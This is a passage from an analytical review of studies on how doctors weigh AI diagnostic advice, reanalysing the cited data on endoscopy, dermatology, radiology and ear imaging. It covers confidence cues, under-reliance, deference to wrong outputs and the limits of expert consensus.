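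Reverberi and colleagues call this behaviour "Bayesian-like" because the endoscopists weighted each opinion by its estimated reliability. It also fits confidence-weighted following. The endoscopists seem to have taken a steady output as a sign of confidence and a flickering one as a sign of uncertainty. The program was wrong more often when its output flickered, so following only steady outputs would have made them somewhat more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice.

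Still, the endoscopists may have judged the advice on its content. They rated the program's confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis, so someone who studied a lesion and concluded that the program was wrong might then have rated its confidence as low.

A more basic problem is that no group watched the videos twice without advice. Doctors who look at a lesion again change some of their diagnoses anyway, and when there are only two possible answers, a doctor who abandons a diagnosis the program disputed ends up agreeing with the program. Such changes should be most common where the first diagnosis was uncertain. Clear lesions may also make both the program's output steadier and the doctor's second look more accurate. Some of the switching in the table would therefore have happened even if the program's diagnosis had not been shown, but it is impossible to tell how much without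 a comparison group.

The link between confidence and following advice also appears in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. The machine's confidence is a less dependable guide because it varies from one program to another. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) describes a model that, when working alone, gave all its wrong predictions the maximum confidence score of 10 out of 10, so anyone who accepted its outputs because its confidence score was high would have accepted all its errors. Radiologists who had the model's support were nevertheless more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong.

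### Sources as a sign of reliability

Machines that answer in words can give other signs of reliability, such as references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answers. Only three of the doctors were still in residency, so this is mainly evidence about specialists.

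The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues conclude that this reliance was "discriminating rather than indiscriminate deference", which fairly describes the totals.

When the doctors judged that at least one source supported the model's answer, they adopted right answers 77% of the time and abandoned their own correct answers for wrong ones 65% of the time. When they judged that no source did, the figures were 34% and 8%. Much of the doctors' ability to tell right advice from wrong therefore came from the sources. This was a reasonable cue, because the model was right on 93% of questions where a majority of raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. It failed when a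 source appeared to support a wrong answer, which happened in 23 of the 48 cases where a doctor had been right and the model wrong.

These doctors checked the answer against a text, but a text can support an answer that does not fit the patient described in the question. A doctor who rejects an answer because its source is irrelevant has better estimated the machine's reliability, but may not have found the fault in the answer itself.

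### Advice with no sign of confidence

An ear endoscopy study from October 2026 gave doctors no such signs. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 100 pictures of eardrums to three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents. The main task was to decide whether each picture showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later the same doctors saw the pictures again in random order, this time with a program's answer. The program gave only a label, with no probability or highlighted area.

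The program was right on 95 of the 100 pictures. With its help, the junior residents' accuracy rose from 54.4% to 86.6%, the professors' from 78.7% to 89.7%, and the senior residents' from 65.0% to 93.8%, passing the professors'.

In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the program's. The doctors accepted the program's answer in 395 of these cases, and it was right in 379. They rejected it in 104 cases and ended up with a correct diagnosis in 33.

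Yi and colleagues do not report separate follow rates for right and wrong advice, but we can bound them from these counts. The 379 correct acceptances were right advice followed, and the other 16 acceptances were wrong advice followed. In the 33 cases where a doctor rejected the program's advice and was correct, the advice must have been wrong. In the remaining 71 rejections the doctor's final answer was wrong, and the program may have been right or, since there were three possible answers, wrong in a different way. If the program was right in all 71, the doctors followed right advice in 379 of 450 cases (84%) and wrong advice in 16 of 49 (33%). If it was wrong in some of them, the first rate is higher and the second is lower, so 84% is a minimum and 33% a maximum. The same calculation works for each group.

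| Group | Disagreements | Accepted | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | at least 76% | at most 16% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | at least 90% | at most 27% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | at least 81% | at most 53% |
| All | 499 | 79% | at least 84% | at most 33% |

All three groups discriminated between right and wrong advice, so doctors can do this without any indication of the program's confidence. The junior residents seem to have done it least well. The program was wrong on five pictures, so the five residents received 25 wrong outputs in total, and they accepted nine of these against their initial diagnosis. Their follow rate for wrong advice was therefore somewhere between 36% and 53%. Of the 48 times they rejected the program's advice, 40 also ended in a wrong diagnosis. All of this rests on five pictures, and the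 groups might have ranked differently on another five.

The junior residents may have followed the program whenever they felt unsure, or they may have looked at the eardrum again and recognised what the label described. Either behaviour could have produced these figures, and Yi and colleagues did not ask about confidence, so their data don't show which did. The doctors had a minute for each picture but took a median of three seconds, both with and without the program. Three seconds may be enough to see a hole in an eardrum, but it leaves little time to weigh one diagnosis against another.

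Some diagnoses changed on rereading here too. In 33 cases, about 4% of the correct diagnoses the program shared, a doctor switched to a wrong diagnosis even though the program had agreed with the correct one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation between readings. Wrong diagnoses were probably more likely than correct ones to change on rereading, and the residents had three more months of training before the second session, so some of the 379 successful switches may have had little to do with the program.

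### Good advice refused

Copying the program's answer every time would have scored 95%, which is higher than any group in the ear study scored. The junior residents fell furthest short, by 8.4 percentage points. Failing to use advice that is better than one's own judgement is called under-reliance, and it is common in experiments where the machine outperforms the clinicians.

The effect was larger in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed a trial in which 18 non-experts and four experts looked for early cancer and its precursors in 96 videos, with and without a program. By their counts, the non-experts were right 68% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the program. The program was right on 85% of the same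 readings.

When the non-experts had been wrong and the program was right, they adopted its answer in 70 of 183 cases (38%). When they had been right and the program was wrong, they adopted its answer in 15 of 52 (29%). They therefore distinguished only weakly between good and bad advice, and the gap is small enough to be chance. The experts switched at the same rate, 28%, whether the program was right (16 of 57 cases) or wrong (5 of 18).

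As in the colonoscopy study, successful switching was associated with a stable output. The program marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay, and Roser and colleagues called an output stable if the overlay stayed on for more than three seconds. The output was stable in 82% of the changes from wrong to right, but in only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. The endoscopists had little confidence in the answers they gave up, whether those were wrong (3.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9) or right (2.8). In interviews, they often gave no specific reason for disregarding the program and said that it "did not feel right". That feeling might reflect expertise or simple reluctance, and the results suggest that it was a poor guide.

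The experts in this study were more confident than the non-experts regardless of how they performed, whereas the colonoscopy experts were less confident than their juniors. How confident people sound is therefore a poor guide to who should take the machine's advice.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. The participants interpreted heart tracings, scans or endoscopy videos, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time, and answered again. They followed the advice in only 28% of disagreements. When they had been wrong and the advice was right, their odds of keeping their own answer were about twice their odds of switching. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one much less often. The exception was a small study of spinal X-rays, in which seven orthopaedic specialists followed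 the advice in 44% of disagreements and usually took it when it was right.

This 28% is far below the follow rates of about 69% in the colonoscopy study and 79% in the ear study. Timing may be part of the reason. Participants in the pooled experiments saw the advice just after committing to an answer, while the endoscopists and ear doctors came back after weeks or months and may have forgotten their first answers. A diagnosis that moved towards the machine's for other reasons in that time would also count as following. The programs differed in accuracy too.

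In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. They read each scan without advice, with a prediction alone, and with a prediction and annotations on the image. Ignoring correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. Annotations reduced the problem, especially in harder cases with a bleed.

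Much of this difference arises because a good program gives far more right advice than wrong, so clinicians have many more chances to ignore right advice than to accept wrong advice. In the Barrett's study, the non-experts ended up wrong 119 times when the program was right, and abandoned a correct answer 15 times when the program was wrong. The balance would shift if the program were worse, or if one kind of mistake did more harm to patients.

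In the head-scan study, ignoring correct advice was also associated with high uncertainty. This doesn't fit well with the idea that clinicians follow the machine when they are unsure, because unsure clinicians should then have been more likely to accept good advice. The disagreement may have made clinicians less confident in their answers, even though they kept them. Or they may have trusted neither themselves nor the program on hard scans. A confidence rating taken before the advice appeared would help to distinguish these explanations.

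### When no one knows how good they are

The sonographers who estimated fetal age by eye had little basis for judging their own reliability, because the task was new to them. Nicolson and colleagues found that they relied on the model appropriately on about two-thirds of the pictures. On the rest, they sometimes ignored the model's estimate when it was better than their own and sometimes followed it when it was worse, and neither mistake was clearly more common.

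In a third session the model also displayed pictures from its training data that it treated as similar to the new one. Appropriate reliance barely changed, at 69.2%, and participants now ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. Individual participants reacted in opposite ways. With the explanations, one participant's answers fell within the model's range on 98% of the pictures, up from 49%, and the average error fell by seven days. The explanations made another participant "lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This participant's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and the average error rose by more than four days.

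Neither age, experience, nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit from the explanations, but those who benefited tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped. Their confidence ratings also shifted from the middle of the scale towards both sides, which may mean that they had begun to distinguish pictures they could judge from those they could not.

### Giving advice the wrong weight

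Clinicians can have a fair idea of how reliable they and the machine are and still combine the two opinions badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this with 227 professional radiologists in the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025). The radiologists read chest X-rays and used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality, with or without a program's probabilities on the screen. They had already read about the program's performance and seen its output on fifty example patients.

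The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice shrank the average gap between their probability estimates and its own by 18%, but did not improve their average accuracy. The advice helped when a radiologist was uncertain without it and did harm when the radiologist was confident that there was no abnormality. It also helped when the program was nearly sure that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the program's probability was in the middle range.

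To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who draws the right conclusion from both opinions. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of final judgement = b × evidence from the machine + d × log-odds of initial judgement

The machine's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both this evidence (b = 1) and their own reading (d = 1). The radiologists gave the machine's evidence about a quarter of full weight (b = 0.26) and their own reading almost full weight (d = 0.87).

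Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the program's output should multiply those odds by ten. The correct result is odds of 2.5 to 1, or 71%. With the radiologists' weights, the result is about 35%, so the radiologist has moved in the right direction but still thinks pneumonia is unlikely.

This mistake alone would have made the advice less helpful but not harmful. The advice did harm because the radiologists treated the machine's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 60%, while the program puts it at 30%. If only one patient in ten has pneumonia, 30% taken alone is evidence for it, and a radiologist who adds it to their own reading will go above 60%. But the program's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist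 should probably go below 60%. In about a fifth of assessments, the radiologists' way of combining the evidence pointed in the wrong direction, and in those cases the advice made their reports less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. Their participants were specialists, whereas the junior residents in the ear study gave the machine much more weight. Non-experts could easily make the second mistake, though, because they need some knowledge of how a program works to realise that it may be reacting to the same shadow.

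Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed data on the same 227 radiologists to test whether those with better self-knowledge gained more from the program. He measured how far each radiologist's average confidence was from their average accuracy when they worked alone. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with about half a percentage point of extra improvement, as much as the average radiologist gained in this analysis. Martin and others had earlier found the same pattern among online volunteers who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

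The result is less secure than it looks, because the association was too weak to distinguish from chance in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one that compared confidence with accuracy separately at ten levels of confidence. The main measure also doesn't show whether clinicians can tell which of their diagnoses are likely to be wrong. A radiologist who is 90% sure of every diagnosis and right on 90% of them has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but cannot tell which tenth to hand over to the machine.

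## Following the machine when it is wrong

Copying advice and checking it look the same when the machine is right, so researchers give clinicians correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, then measure how much accuracy falls when the advice is wrong. The drop can be very large. To tell whether deference caused it, we also need to know how accurate the same clinicians would have been without advice, and not every experiment measured that.

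### Wrong recommendations from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors whose training should have made them hard to mislead. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

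Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free recommendations and 76.1% in the other.

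Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average understates the effect on those three. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the errors lowered first-choice diagnostic accuracy on the altered ones by about 28 points, to roughly 62%. A physician who copied every altered recommendation would have got none of them right, provided that each error affected the main diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But even if the other 30% were right on 90% of the altered cases, those who consulted it were still right on about half, so they can't generally have accepted whatever it recommended.

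No group worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference between the group given correct advice and the group given some wrong advice could reflect harm from the errors, benefit from correct advice, or both. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, the errors did no harm and the whole difference is the benefit of correct advice. If they would have scored 85%, the whole difference is harm from the errors.

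Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study clinical diagnosis, raise a different objection. They argue that wrong information from a colleague does the same harm, so the trial does not show deference to machines in particular. The trial did not test this, because no group received the same text under a colleague's name. Experiments that did vary the label give little reason to think that doctors defer more to machines than to people. In Gaube's 2021 chest X-ray study, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever source they believed it came from. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found two in which clinicians accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person.

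Doctors can also defer to people, though. A junior doctor can adopt a consultant's opinion regardless of its merits. If colleagues' errors do as much damage as the machine's, "automation bias" is the wrong name for the problem, but the physicians may still have been deferring.

Instead of deferring, the physicians may have checked the recommendations and missed the errors. Anyone who uses evidence will do worse when part of it is false. Asking the physicians for a diagnosis before they saw the recommendation would have helped, because a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis evidently knew enough to make it. Without that first answer, a wrong final diagnosis could be due to deference, a missed error or not knowing the disease.

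The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to the chatbot's errors, even when they were free to ignore it. It doesn't show whether the course reduced the damage, because every participant had taken it. (A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues on 72 physicians with AI training.)

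### Explanations for wrong answers

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did collect first answers. The paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes two experiments with photographs of skin.

In the easier one, 623 lay people judged whether the lesion in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. A program was right about ten of the 12 and wrong about two. Some participants answered alone, then saw the program's output and answered again. Others saw the output from the start. Depending on the group, the prediction came with a confidence figure only, a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, three similar images, or a short written explanation. Among participants who answered alone before seeing the output, overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how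 their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Form of the output | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

In every row the loss is larger than the gain. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, mentions this imbalance when describing lay people's reliance on the model in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report. But much of the imbalance is arithmetic, because people who are right 70% of the time on their own can gain at most 30 points from right outputs and lose up to 70 from wrong ones. If they followed the model in 40% of disagreements, whether or not it was right, they would gain 12 points and lose 28.

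We can run the same calculation backwards to estimate how often people followed the program. With written explanations, lay people followed it in about 44% of disagreements when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. When they saw only its prediction and confidence, they followed it in about 28% and 21%, respectively. These estimates assume that people working alone were equally accurate on both kinds of image. If the images that misled the program were also harder for people, they followed wrong outputs more often than estimated and were worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

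On these figures, written explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the program's answer and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence comparing forms of output is not very strong. Written explanations widened the gap between gains and losses by more than chance would easily explain, but neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself.

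The explanations came from GPT-4V, a now old model. Xu and colleagues gave it each image with the diagnostic program's label and asked it to explain that label, whether or not the label was right. In one case the program had labelled an atypical but harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, a standard warning sign of melanoma. The explanations seldom included invented features and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

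A participant who looked for the mismatch may well have found some, and so checked the explanation against the image but still accepted a wrong diagnosis, because they did not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. Lay people's losses therefore do not prove that they stopped looking. Another result is harder to reconcile with careful checking. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of every explanation. When the program was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still improved by about 9 to 11 points more with written explanations than with similar images or heat maps of equally poor quality.

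Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested explanations on people closer to clinical work. They randomised 111 novice medical students and included a control group that received no explanation, so they could tell whether misleading explanations did harm or only failed to help. Misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy compared with the control group, and correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

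Teng and colleagues conclude that for these students the risk of plausible misinformation outweighs the benefit of correct guidance. Students who adopted whatever they read should also have gained from correct explanations, but how much depends on how often they were wrong without them. Students who are right 85% of the time alone and follow the machine in 40% of disagreements would gain 6 percentage points from correct advice and lose 34 from wrong advice. A trial of this size could easily detect the loss and miss the gain, so finding only harm would be consistent with deference. If the students were much less accurate than that, something other than deference must explain why correct explanations failed to help.

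The students who received misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so following the machine only when unsure would not protect them.

### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

Xu and colleagues gave their harder task to 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Participants saw 12 photographs of skin disease, mostly of four conditions that doctors diagnose less accurately on dark skin, and typed up to three diagnoses in order of preference. The program diagnosed roughly 79% of the photographs correctly.

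The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the program and about 33% of the time with it. They improved most when they saw only the program's prediction and confidence (25.8 percentage points) and least when they saw written explanations (17.7), although this difference could be due to chance. When the program was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever form its output took. In Zewe's report, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the program against their training, so they catch a bad explanation.

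That would mean the physicians judged the advice on its content. However, only 11.5% of their diagnoses were correct before they saw the program's output, so their accuracy had little room to fall. About half of the physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the output, and each of them saw two or three wrong outputs, which makes about 190 readings in all. If they were as accurate on these photographs as on the others, they started with the right answer in only about 22 of those readings. If they had then switched to the program's wrong answer in a third of those 22, they would have lost about seven correct readings, and their accuracy would have dropped by about four points.

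In the remaining 170 or so readings, the physicians were wrong to begin with, so switching to the program's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their score. The lay people's task had only two options, so each time they followed a wrong output against their own judgement, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Accuracy therefore reflects the following of wrong advice in the lay experiment but misses most of it in the physicians' experiment.

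The scoring also failed to show some of the cases where physicians followed the program. With its help, physicians included the right diagnosis among their three entries about 60% of the time, compared with 16% without it. In about a quarter of readings, then, the right diagnosis was in second or third place, and most of these entries must have come from the program. Physicians seem to have often kept their own diagnosis first and added the program's below it. Adding a wrong output this way doesn't lower a physician's first-choice score, whether or not they noticed the error.

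None of this shows that the physicians followed wrong outputs. Doctors can often tell that a rash is not Lyme disease without knowing what it is, because ruling out one suggestion takes less knowledge than naming the right disease among hundreds. Written explanations also made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the program), which suggests that they gave the explanations some thought. Nor did they always copy the program, since a physician who always put its answer first would have been right 79% of the time. Someone could settle the matter by counting how often the physicians typed in the program's wrong diagnosis after seeing it.

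The same data show how misleading it can be to compare right advice with wrong advice, as Qazi and colleagues had to do. Among physicians who saw only the prediction and confidence, the change in accuracy was about 35 points worse when the program was wrong than when it was right. But their accuracy with wrong outputs was about the same as without any output, so nearly all of that gap came from the improvement when the program was right.

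### Earning the label "deferential"

Xu and colleagues also classified individual participants as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the program was wrong. This definition works tolerably for people who are good at the task. A lay person who ignores the program and is right 70% of the time will miss two cases where the program is wrong only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A physician who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time will miss both 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and so will usually count as deferential despite ignoring the program.

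This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' emphasised finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the program's output. Among lay people, initial accuracy was 65.8% in the deferential group and 72.5% in the others. Among physicians, the adjusted gap was about 19 points, which is larger than the average physician's accuracy. If participants can avoid being labelled deferential only by getting hard cases right, the label will pick out weak readers even if nobody defers. Weak readers may well defer more, since they have better reason to, but the physicians' results are poor evidence of it.

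The comparison between physicians and medical students has the same weakness. After adjustment, the share of participants labeled deferential was 6.7 points higher among students, and 7.3 points higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, takes this as a sign that clinical experience protects doctors from bad advice. But a student who ignored the program and was right 8% of the time would be labeled deferential 85% of the time, about six points more often than the physician in the calculation above, so a small difference in unaided skill could produce most of the gap. Xu and colleagues also report that students relied more on the program both when it was right and when it was wrong, which is better evidence because it does not depend on the label.

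### Seeing the machine's answer first

The label is less of a problem when researchers assign people to groups at random, because weak readers should then be equally common in each group. Xu and colleagues did this to test whether it matters when people see the program's output. Some participants answered first and then saw the output. The others saw it first, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden.

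Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the program's answer came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that the effect was visible even among physicians. But neither increase was statistically significant in the 2025 analysis after allowing for differences between participants. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point increase is three or four people.

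The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either population. Lay people who saw the program's answer first changed in accuracy by only 0.2 points when they reconsidered without it, so the advice seems to have kept influencing their answers. This would raise accuracy when the program is right and lower it when it is wrong. Because the program was right on ten of the 12 images, the two effects could easily cancel out in the total.

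### Outcomes that contradict the machine

In the skin experiments, participants had to spot the program's mistakes by examining a photograph, and many lacked the knowledge to do it. Viñas and colleagues gave doctors evidence that required no such knowledge. In two experiments from July 2026, described in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), doctors judged a treatment for an invented disease. An AI classified each patient's sensitivity to the treatment as high or low and recommended more doses for patients with high sensitivity. The classification was wrong, and the doctors could see which patients recovered.

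In the first experiment the treatment worked moderately well in both groups of patients, but the doctors judged it highly effective for those labelled "highly sensitive" and moderately effective for the others. In the second experiment patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, and the doctors still made the same mistake of judging it more effective for the labelled patients. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier, similar study by Viñas and colleagues. This is not very surprising, because the disease was invented and the doctors had no more expertise in it than lay people.

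The doctors adopted the machine's classification despite having seen evidence against it, which looks like deference. Viñas proposes a more specific mechanism, the causal illusion, in which people believe that one event causes another when the two merely occur together. Suppose 60% of patients recover with or without the drug, and a doctor treats 40 of the 50 patients labelled highly sensitive but only 10 of the 50 labelled lowly sensitive. The doctor will see 24 treated patients recover in the first group and 6 in the second. The drug will appear to suit the first group better unless the doctor works out the recovery rate among untreated patients.

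A doctor could make this mistake even while watching every outcome closely, so DHInsights goes too far in calling it "professional laziness". The mechanism does not require an AI. A label from a blood test could well have the same effect, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies to these experiments too. Still, the results weaken the hope that clinicians will discover a program's errors from experience, because clinicians who act on its classifications see outcomes that seem to confirm them.

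### Beginners compared with experts

The most striking figures on experience come from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated the system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

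The radiologists gave no grade of their own beforehand, so we can measure only adherence, the share of final grades that match the suggestion. When the suggestion was right, adherence equals accuracy. When it was wrong, the number of errors is an upper limit on how many suggestions they accepted, as in the ear endoscopy study.

| Readers | Correct when suggestion right | Correct when suggestion wrong | Wrong suggestions accepted |
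|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | at most 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | at most 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | at most 54.5% |

The inexperienced readers accepted 79.7% of right suggestions and may have accepted 80.2% of wrong ones. They did not copy every suggestion, but their results are compatible with rejecting one in five at random. The very experienced readers must have told some right suggestions from wrong ones, since they accepted 82.3% of right suggestions and at most 54.5% of wrong ones. Even so, they misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

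All three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a department that audited only those cases would see little difference between beginners and experienced clinicians.

As in the ChatGPT trial, nobody worked without suggestions, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. The sequence also encouraged trust, because a reader who began with no opinion of the system and saw it get ten out of ten right could reasonably have put its accuracy at about 90%, when it was about to drop to 70%. A wrong grade for every third or fourth mammogram is also a severe test for people who have just been given reason to trust the system. The study gives a good idea of how far suggestions can sway beginners, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in clinics.

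Other experiments gave mixed results. The junior residents in the ear endoscopy study accepted more wrong advice than the professors did, but they clearly discriminated between right and wrong advice. In the colonoscopy study, wrong advice harmed the experts' performance more than the non-experts'. Jackson and colleagues' review of studies published up to May 2025 also found mixed results. Of the ten studies that examined whether expertise affected what clinicians did with advice, five found that experts agreed with the machine or moved towards it less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship. Findings on attitudes were more consistent, with experts trusting the machine less or finding it less helpful than non-experts did in four of five studies.

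Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. The most common one in the review was adherence, which includes cases where the clinician already agreed with the machine before seeing its advice. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time on a two-option task, and its errors are independent of the clinician's. An expert who is right 85% of the time will agree with it on 78% of cases before seeing its output, and a novice who is right 65% of the time will agree on 62%. If both end up agreeing with it on 85% of cases, a study that measures agreement will show no effect of expertise, even though the expert followed the machine in about 32% of initial disagreements and the novice in about 61%.

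Jackson and colleagues also left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, because they wanted the results to generalise to other clinicians. That rule excludes Dratsch's study of 27 radiologists and the study of 21 endoscopists, which had opposite results on experience. Only two of the larger studies reported directly on whether experts and non-experts differ in following incorrect advice, and in both the experts followed it less.

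## Trust in expert annotation pools and the wisdom of crowds

Beginners may have a reason to accept an output they cannot check. The trainee who measured the ventricle at 54 millimetres, and whose program displays 48, might reason that many experts labelled the images the program learned from, that so many experts are rarely all wrong together, and that 48 is therefore probably more accurate than 54.

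The trainee can reach this conclusion without looking at the picture again, and it applies equally to every other picture. Someone who relied on it alone would show blanket deference, and someone who used it only when unsure would show confidence-weighted following. The middle step relies on the wisdom of crowds, which has a sound mathematical basis, but the conclusion holds only if the experts' errors are largely unrelated and the program reproduces the answer the experts would have given collectively.

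### Why a pool beats its members

Suppose each expert's measurement equals the true diameter plus a random error, and one expert's error has nothing to do with another's. Some experts will measure too wide and others too narrow, so their errors partly cancel when we average them. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, then for n experts:

standard deviation of the average = σ ÷ √n

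In the test by Howard and colleagues, the experts' measurements of the ventricle at its widest had a standard deviation of 3.3 millimetres around the consensus. If their errors were independent, the average of 13 measurements would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 millimetres. The benefit of each extra expert shrinks quickly, since averaging four experts' measurements halves the standard deviation and halving it again takes 16 experts.

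The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a similar result for votes in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that an odd number of independent voters choose between two answers and that each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, three independent experts might each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a scan shows a cleft. All three would be right 34.3% of the time and exactly two would be right 44.1%, so the majority would be right 78.4% of the time. With 13 experts, the figure is 93.8%.

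The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single expert when each expert is more likely to be wrong than right. If each expert has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a 13-expert panel is right 23% of the time.

### Errors that experts share

Experts in one specialty have read the same textbooks, and they all see the same misleading shadow on a scan. Suppose the 13 experts are still right 70% of the time on average, but each is right 80% of the time on ordinary scans, which make up four-fifths of the total, and only 30% of the time on the rest, which contain a misleading shadow. The majority is then right on 99% of the ordinary scans and 6% of the misleading ones. Overall accuracy is 81% instead of 94%, and a larger panel would not improve it.

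A trainee who tossed a coin would do far better than the panel on the misleading scans. A program trained on the panel's judgments would probably repeat its errors, so the assumption that so many experts can't all be wrong is least reliable on the scans where the trainee most needs to catch an error.

Shared errors limit averages in the same way:

variance of the average = variance of the shared error + (variance of the individual errors ÷ n)

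If the experts shared an error with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, in addition to individual errors with a standard deviation of 3.3, the error in the average of 13 experts would have a standard deviation of 2.2 millimetres. Adding more experts could not bring it below 2.

Howard and colleagues could not have detected such an error, because they measured everyone's deviation from the experts' consensus. Nine of the 13 experts who set this standard had also labelled the training pictures. If those nine habitually placed the lower mark too far into the chamber, the network would have learned to do the same, and its error would have counted as accuracy. This could plausibly have happened with the trainee's picture, because the experts also found it hard to distinguish the back wall from the mitral valve apparatus.

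The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how much numbers should count in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), which asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He argued that an additional expert adds evidence only in so far as that expert judges independently. A guru with a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru says provides no more evidence than the guru alone, since the followers would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. We can express the weight of two experts' agreement as a ratio:

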